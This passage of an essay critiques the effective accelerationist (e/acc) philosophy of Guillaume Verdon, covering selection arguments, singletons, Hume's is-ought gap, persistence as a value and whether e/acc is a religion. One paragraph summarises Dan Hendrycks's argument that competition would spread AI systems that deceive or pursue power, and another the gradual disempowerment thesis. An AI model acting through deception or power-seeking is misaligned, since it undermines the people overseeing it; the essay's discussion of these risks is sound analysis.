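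A trait that helps individuals win can also leave the group worse off. Forest trees put a lot of wood into their trunks to shade their neighbours. If they all stayed short, they would get the same light for much less wood, but a taller mutant would then overshadow them. Competition can leave companies worse off as a group in the same way.

Verdon's better argument, which he made to Hsu, is that a varied population is more likely to contain something that suits new conditions when they arise. Hsu objected that people worried about AI would accept as much variance as possible if they could cut the risk of disaster. Verdon replied that they couldn't cut that risk without also losing disruptive inventions, which come from the same extremes.

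Filters can sometimes remove harmful variants before they spread. Drug companies try thousands of compounds, and trials stop most of the dangerous ones before millions of people take them. Verdon's own standard of persistence makes such filters more valuable, because the chance of surviving many years is the product of the chances of surviving each one. A civilisation that each year had a 90% chance of doubling its wealth and a 10% chance of dying out would have a high average return but only a 12% chance of lasting twenty years. Whether anyone can build a good filter for AI is a practical question that Fisher's theorem doesn't answer.

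### One replicator or many

In their July 2026 exchange on X, Verdon and roon disagreed about where selection leads. Verdon said physics makes a singleton far from optimal. Roon answered that one superior replicator could take nearly everything, and Verdon replied that variety protects against change.

The arithmetic behind Fisher's theorem supports roon's view. At constant rates, the 3% type in the example goes from half the population to 99% in about 230 years. Something similar seems to have happened early in life's history. Every known organism descends from one common ancestor and uses nearly the same genetic code, and whatever competed with that ancestor has left no known survivors. But Verdon can point out that the descendants split into millions of species, because no single body does well in both a hot spring and a treetop. He can also point to Ireland in the 1840s, where many of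 the poor depended on one variety of potato and blight ruined it.

Verdon and roon could both be right, because Verdon is describing what lasts longest and roon is describing what wins first. Selection favors whatever has an advantage now, even if that advantage won't last. A singleton that would prove fragile over a million years could still eliminate every rival in its first decade.

Verdon raises more specific objections to central control in the Manifold interview. A central AI, however clever, can take in only so much of its surroundings, and anyone who corrupts it controls the whole system. These are good reasons not to run the world from one computer. They are weaker objections to millions of copies of one AI that explore separately and share the same goals, although a flaw common to all the copies would still be dangerous. Verdon himself does not rely on inefficiency to prevent a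 singleton, since he warns in the same interview that Anthropic seems to be on the edge of creating one.

### Whether conscious minds would win

The claim in the *Notes* that unconscious "zombie" intelligences would lose out also depends on selection. Beff Jezos and bayeslord give no mechanism by which this would happen. They might say that consciousness evolved in animals and so must be useful, but it may be useful only to brains made of neurons. If an unconscious system could do the same work with less energy, it would have the thermodynamic advantage.

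The philosopher Nick Bostrom described how this could happen in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), long before e/acc existed. He imagines people who have copied their minds into computers. To stay competitive, they buy one ability after another from outside suppliers, beginning with arithmetic and language and eventually including decisions about their own lives. Those who keep their minds whole slowly lose ground. The result could be a rich and intricate society in which nobody is conscious. In a milder version, the workers remain conscious but have dropped humour, love and play because endless drudgery pays better.

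Bostrom considers whether consciousness might survive as an extravagant display, like a peacock's tail. He doubts it, partly because advanced minds could reproduce without courtship and could let auditors inspect their abilities directly. He argues that the evolution of people from microbes gives us little reason to be confident that evolution leads somewhere good, though he doesn't predict a society without consciousness. Even if life had died out on 99.9% of the planets where it began before producing intelligent beings, all intelligent beings would still look back on a history of progress.

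Bostrom's remedy is a singleton, the outcome Verdon most fears. A country could tax outsourcing and subsidise conscious minds, but rivals that did neither would overtake it, so only a singleton could steer evolution for long. Bostrom uses the word broadly enough to include a democratic world government, a stable alliance or even a shared moral code that enforces itself, and his singleton could leave plenty of room for experiment. Hsu made much the same argument about AI, using Singapore as the example of a country that keeps building while others stop. Verdon accepted that control would have to cover the whole planet, and said he would rather die than let a world government with a singleton AI come about. He and Bostrom largely agree about the pressure of competition, but disagree about whether unchecked competition or the power needed to check it is the greater danger.

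Some AI safety researchers start from the same pressure. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI systems meet the usual conditions for evolution. They vary, new ones inherit features from old ones, and some spread more than others. He expects competing companies and armies to hand more decisions to whichever systems get results. If deception or the pursuit of power helps a system get results, those traits will spread too. Farmers, who can reject a dangerous bull, have bred cattle to be docile, but Hendrycks expects competition to leave AI developers less free to reject a dangerous system that gets results.

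In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without assuming that any AI tries to seize power. They argue that economies and states have served people tolerably well partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over those roles, they expect institutions to have less reason to look after people, and people to have less leverage to correct them. Like Hendrycks's argument, this is a forecast of a process that nobody has yet observed in full.

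In the Manifold interview, Verdon claims that capitalism turns self-interest into "emergent altruism". But markets reward serving people who have something to offer in return. Personal ownership of AI, which Verdon advocates, might help, since people who own productive machines still have something to sell when nobody needs their labour. However, owners who left more decisions to their machines would tend to earn more than those who made more decisions themselves, and could buy them out.

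## Whether the process deserves obedience, and whether e/acc is a religion

Even if Verdon is right about the physics, and driven matter does tend towards intelligence, markets and greater energy use, that alone gives nobody a reason to help the process along. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume complained that writers on morals reason for a while about what is the case and then move, without explanation, to what ought to be. Purely factual premises don't entail a conclusion about what ought to be. If the universe favours growth, and cheap electricity speeds growth up, then the universe favours cheap electricity. To conclude that a government should build power stations, someone has to add the premise that people should do what the universe favours, and physics doesn't supply it.

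Verdon answered the objection in a thread on X. He wrote that people can derive "what ought to be (what is probable)" from the equations for matter far from equilibrium. English does allow that use of the word. "The train ought to be here by now" is a prediction, and the speaker doesn't think that trains have duties. Hume was writing about the "ought" in "you ought to pay her back", which can be true of someone who almost certainly won't. Verdon knew he had swapped one for the other, since he admitted in the same thread that he was "purposefully misconstruing the two definitions". He then argued that selection makes them converge:

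1. What people think they ought to do depends on their values.
2. They get their values from their culture.
3. Cultures compete, and selection determines which value systems last.
4. The survivors will be those that favour the growth of the groups that hold them.
5. This selection is a by-product of dissipative adaptation, as genetic evolution is.

Even if every step of the argument holds, the conclusion is only about which values people will end up with, not which values are right. Slaveholding societies lasted for thousands of years, and many grew rich. If survival made a value right, the abolitionists would have been wrong until they won, and they would become wrong again if slavery came back.

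The fourth step is also shaky as a forecast. In the Manifold interview, Verdon says that accelerationists have a "literal evolutionary advantage", while people who fear technology remove themselves from the gene pool. Yet the Amish restrict technology, and their population doubles about every twenty years. San Francisco, where e/acc is popular, has the smallest share of children of any large American city. Verdon could reply that ideas also spread by persuasion, and that the Amish rely on an army and hospitals that other people maintain. Both points are fair, but they make it much harder to say which values selection will favour.

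Some philosophers start from Verdon's premise and reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), Sharon Street argued that if evolution pushed our moral beliefs towards whatever helped our ancestors reproduce, those beliefs would match moral truths independent of us only by a remarkable coincidence. She concluded that value depends on the attitudes of creatures that value things. Verdon could accept that, but most such creatures care a good deal about not suffering, so on Street's view avoiding suffering would have value for them.

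### A better defence than Verdon's

A moral naturalist, who thinks moral facts are part of the natural world, could offer him a stronger argument. Chemists had to discover that water is H₂O because the meaning of the word "water" doesn't entail it. Richard Boyd argued in *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988) that "good" may likewise refer to a natural property that people identify by investigation. If so, Hume's point about entailment doesn't rule out that goodness is persistence, any more than it rules out that water is H₂O.

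Philippa Foot's *Natural Goodness* (2001) is closer to biology. She argued that an oak with shallow roots is defective, and that we can know this from how oaks live, without importing a value. She thought human virtues and vices work in a similar way.

These arguments make it defensible to give ethics a natural basis, but they don't support Verdon's candidate, persistence. Chemists accepted that water is H₂O because it explained what people already knew about water. A theory that goodness is persistence would likewise have to explain most of what people already know about goodness, such as why torture is bad even when the victim lives to old age. Boyd's candidate was a cluster of human needs that includes friendship and autonomy. Foot judged an oak by how oaks live, which she explicitly distinguished from evolutionary success.

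### Pain as a faulty instrument

Verdon tries to give part of this explanation with his 2026 idea that pleasure and pain are only noisy estimates of persistence. He says in the Manifold interview that a break-up hurts because it lowers the chance of passing on one's genes or ideas. When rationalists ask him why he wants to maximise suffering, he asks them what suffering is, since physics has no such quantity.

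The fact that a feeling evolved to track something doesn't show that the thing it tracks is what matters. A smoke alarm does matter because of fires, and anyone who silences it while the kitchen burns has made a bad mistake. But sweet taste evolved as a signal of calories, and people who enjoy a peach are not making a mistake about calories.

Chronic pain is a useful test of Verdon's account because it often provides no information about survival. Doctors treat it because it hurts, but on his account it is a faulty reading, and there is nothing to fix if the patient would live and work just as long either way.

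Verdon has a stronger argument against the view that only pleasure counts. Robert Nozick made a similar point in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) by imagining a machine that would give its user any experience they liked. Many people say they would refuse to plug in, so they must care about something besides how life feels. But few would change their minds if the machine also added fifty years to their lives. They want real friends and real achievements, which valuing only persistence also leaves out. A case against hedonism also doesn't refute effective altruism as a whole, and Verdon told Hsu he didn't know whether all effective altruists were hedonists.

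Verdon's own nightmare, a world government that uses a single AI to manufacture consent, is a hard case for judging futures by persistence. He expects this government to stagnate until an asteroid destroys it. But suppose it deflects every asteroid for a billion years while its subjects are miserable. By that standard, this would be one of the best futures available. Yet Verdon says of his nightmare that "it's no way to live", which is a judgement about the quality of a life, and most people would agree with it.

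A civilisation could also feel nothing at all. For example, self-repairing machines without conscious experience could surround the Sun, use all its light and keep going until it dies. They would score extremely well on both persistence and power. The *Notes* predict that unconscious minds will lose out, but that doesn't explain what would be wrong with such a civilisation if it did arise.

It is also unclear what is supposed to persist. Verdon told Hsu that a lineage which stays the same eventually dies out, while one that changes quickly loses "mutual information" with its origins, meaning that the descendants reveal less about their ancestors. He gives no rule for balancing change against similarity to those ancestors. Humans are doing badly compared with cyanobacteria if similarity matters a lot, because some fossils of these microbes are nearly two billion years old and look much like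 living ones. But if similarity matters little, a future without anything recognisably human could count as our persistence.

### Which one is the proxy?

A commenter on the rationalist forum LessWrong described e/acc as a mistake about goals. In this account, its supporters start out liking various things about the world, for reasons they can't fully state. They notice that those things tend to go with some measurable quantity, such as energy use, and begin to judge the world by that quantity because it is easier. They then forget that the quantity was a stand-in, and favor it even when it conflicts with what they originally liked.

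Verdon's argument about pain reverses this. He thinks people mistook pleasure for the goal when it was only a proxy for persistence. The commenter expected a similar reply, that humanity had rebelled against the universe's true goal by developing desires for love and friendship.

One way to choose between the two accounts is to see which quantity people give up when they can't have more of both. Americans use about twice as much energy per person as Germans and die about two years younger, and hardly anyone thinks Germany should use more energy for its own sake. Verdon himself has changed the quantity he emphasizes from entropy to free energy, then to persistence and total intelligence. The most likely explanation is that he already has a good future in mind, full of long lives and discoveries, and is looking for a quantity that fits it.

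Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, pressed Verdon on this in a three-hour debate, Machine Learning Street Talk's *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer* (2024). Separate parts of the debate covered growth versus value and "is" versus "ought". By one LessWrong reader's account, Verdon said that e/acc was about free energy, not entropy, and Leahy asked whether it should then want to collapse the false vacuum. In some physical theories, empty space is a "false vacuum", meaning that it is not in its lowest energy state. If it collapsed, a bubble of the lower state would spread at nearly the speed of light, releasing enormous energy and destroying everything it reached.

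LessWrong readers disagreed about whether this was fair. One called it bad faith, saying that Leahy gets opponents to name their ultimate goal and then attacks it by taking it to the extreme. Another granted that people who value something normally allow exceptions, but answered that Verdon claims to take his values from the Crooks theorem, whose exponent contains no allowance for them. A third doubted that anyone could harness a collapsing vacuum to do work, in which case its energy wouldn't count as free energy. This last reply addresses the example but raises the question of what the work is for, and thermodynamics doesn't distinguish between energy used to run a hospital and energy used to run a prison.

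Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, reviewed the debate in *On the Debate Between Jezos and Leahy*. He shared many of Verdon's views on other subjects when Verdon was being reasonable, and he liked several of Verdon's questions to Leahy. But he complained that Verdon kept switching between modest claims and much stronger ones. He also noted that Verdon had, at least once, clearly said that free energy and growth were not the only things he valued for their own sake. This contradicts the common view that Verdon would sacrifice anything for more energy. It also undermines most of the argument from physics, because anyone with several values needs a way to weigh them, and the equations don't provide one.

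Two months earlier, Mowshowitz had written that Verdon would accept human extinction for the sake of growth, though he added that perhaps 15% of people who used the e/acc label agreed with Verdon. Some readers objected that Mowshowitz had overlooked the passages in the *Notes* about spreading consciousness. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the view that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, thought he and Verdon agreed about what different actions would lead to and disagreed only about whether those outcomes were good. The readers' objection suggests that the two men also disagree about facts. Verdon expects competition to produce conscious successors, and if he came to doubt that, his own values might give him a reason to slow down.

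### If nobody can stop it

Verdon told Hsu that progress is inevitable and that "you don't actually have the power to stop progress". In the same interview he described his campaign as a war for space in people's minds, fought because opinion shapes policy. He thinks his side has won for now, and that without it the outcomes would have been pretty bad. But if progress would happen anyway, his campaign can't have made a difference to it.

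Marxists also had to explain why anyone should work for a revolution they considered inevitable. Marx wrote in the preface to *Capital* (1867) that a society can't skip the stages of its development but can "shorten and lessen the birth-pangs". Verdon gives a similar answer, which he sums up as "accelerate or die". He argues that the destination is fixed, but that people who resist will cause "unnecessary suffering on the way there" and will themselves fade out while others go ahead.

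This is consistent, but it creates two problems for him. He must treat suffering as something that matters, after telling the rationalists that it isn't even an objective thing. He also makes delay look minor, because if progress is certain to resume, a ten-year pause loses only ten years. Nick Bostrom compared delay with existential risk in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). Suppose a civilisation that gets safely through the arrival of advanced AI can expect to last a billion years. Raising its chance of getting through by one percentage point adds ten million expected years, a million times what the pause loses. Asteroids don't change the result much. One as large as the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs arrives about once in a hundred million years, so the chance of one during the pause is about one in ten million.

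Verdon can reply that a pause might never end, because whoever enforced it would keep the power. That is a serious worry, but it assumes that people can stop progress after all. He can also deny that a pause would make AI safer, but that is a dispute about evidence and doesn't depend on whether progress is inevitable.

His talk of hyperstition raises the same difficulty. Nick Land's circle used the word for a belief that helps to make itself true. Verdon warns that people who obsess over AI disaster are making it more likely, and he credits his own optimism with getting his company started. If beliefs can change the future that much, more than one future must be possible.

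Acceleration might still be worthwhile for its benefits. The American magazine Mother Jones argues that many problems, including child mortality and homelessness, already have working solutions that lawmakers and donors won't fund, and that hearing about them from a machine won't change their minds. This is a good point about homelessness but a weaker one about Alzheimer's disease, which has no cure to fund.

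### Gnon and Moloch

Land used the name "Gnon" for a power that punishes anyone who ignores it. The name is a reversed abbreviation of "Nature or Nature's God", a phrase adapted from the Declaration of Independence. The "or" lets believers and atheists agree that reality has laws and enforces them, without settling who made them. Gnon promises nothing, whereas Verdon's thermodynamic god is a friendlier figure that created us and rewards those who help it.

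Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied to the advice to obey Gnon in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). He used the name Moloch, an ancient god associated with child sacrifice, for competition that forces people to give up what they value. In one of his examples, a thousand fish farms share a lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month without pollution, but each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so none makes a profit. If all the farms install filters, which cost $300 a month each, every farm earns $700. A farm that then removes its filter earns $999, so every owner is tempted to remove theirs, and if they all do, profits fall back to zero.

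Alexander concluded that Gnon and Moloch are the same thing. Obedience may help a person or a country last slightly longer than its neighbours, but competition keeps removing whatever doesn't help to win, eventually including what the obedient were trying to protect. He wanted humanity to build a superintelligence that shares human values and have it overrule the competition. This is close to Bostrom's singleton, and Verdon would see it as likely to lead to tyranny. But anyone can accept Alexander's account of the problem and prefer a different solution, such as an enforceable contract among the fish farmers.

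Verdon partly accepts the diagnosis too, since he thinks humans will have to change or fade out, and says he is at peace with all the paths this might take. He offers little to people who aren't, except a warning that they will lose.

If technology and markets have a will, its interpreters also disagree about whether it includes capitalism. Benjamin Noys, the critic who coined "accelerationism" more than a decade ago, defines it in *The Corpse of Accelerationism* (2025) as a movement that embraces technology to break through to a postcapitalist future. Verdon, by contrast, wants to speed up capitalism itself.

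### Sermons from physics

The founders' own wording invites comparison with religion. The *Notes* call for "faith" in the process of adaptation and for people to follow the "will of the universe". In the Manifold interview, Verdon says that climbing the Kardashev scale "is our destiny", calls Elon Musk's pitch for his companies "e/acc gospel", and speaks of converting people in the real world. He recalls messages from depressed people who feared AI, found his philosophy and "were saved".

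A contributor to *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, says that Verdon and his friends in effect worship entropy, but that they would honestly deny it because to them it feels like observing the truth. The description fits the 2022 texts better than Verdon's present view.

The philosopher Émile Torres places e/acc in a longer tradition. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Timnit Gebru and Torres group transhumanism, cosmism, effective altruism and several related movements, and trace them to twentieth-century eugenics. Torres had already called longtermism, the view that the far future should dominate our moral choices, a quasi-religious worldview. Torres regards the quarrel between e/acc and people who fear AI as a dispute within that tradition, in which both sides want a vast post-human civilisation and differ mainly about the danger on the way.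 This account fits Verdon and Bostrom fairly well, but it fits much less well those who fear AI because they want their children to live to adulthood.

Some of e/acc's supporters welcome its spiritual side. Giulio Prisco, a futurist who calls himself an extropian and a cosmist, accepts much of the intellectual ancestry that Torres objects to. In Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023), he agrees that people should "align with the will of the universe". But he doesn't think e/acc's physics is sufficient, and expects that explaining life and consciousness will take new physics, perhaps very different from today's.

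Verdon says that e/acc is "like philosophy" and not an ideology, with a morality built up from physics. He describes Beff Jezos as an "instrumental character" whose exaggerations spread better than careful posts. Some of the religious language may therefore be advertising, though he also denies that the character is merely an act. He uses religious language about his opponents too. He imagines the heads of AI companies exploiting a "cult" of clever people who fear AI, and he says that the rationalists of Berkeley excommunicate those who leave.

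In 2023 the journalist Mike Solana defended e/acc as "not a cult", or even a movement, but just "a funny, technologically progressive meme". Mowshowitz replied that memes don't have manifestos or badges of loyalty that people put in their profiles. But political parties have manifestos and football supporters wear badges, so his reply shows that e/acc is a movement but doesn't show that it is a religion.

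In 1912 the sociologist Émile Durkheim gave a stricter test, defining a religion as a unified system of beliefs and practices about sacred things that joins its followers into one moral community. E/acc has a creation story and a destiny, and Verdon calls living matter "extremely precious", but the movement has very little practice. Its supporters have no prayers, rites or weekly meetings, and many would give different accounts of what they believe. The thermodynamic god can't hear or forgive anyone. Verdon would like to upload his mind one day, but he isn't counting on it and says he doesn't need to live forever.

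The comparison does point to a problem with how Verdon responds to disagreement. He often attributes it to his critics' psychology, saying they are anxious, afraid of losing their friends, or unwilling to update their picture of the world. That may be true of some of them, but he could explain away any objection like this, so it doesn't help him tell good objections from bad ones. His critics do the same thing when they call e/acc a cult without addressing its arguments.

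None of this settles whether e/acc is true. Georges Lemaître, who proposed in 1927 that the universe is expanding, was a Catholic priest, and astronomers accepted the idea because distant galaxies are moving away. When Pope Pius XII suggested in 1951 that the new cosmology supported the Christian account of creation, Lemaître objected. He thought a physical theory should be kept entirely out of religious questions.
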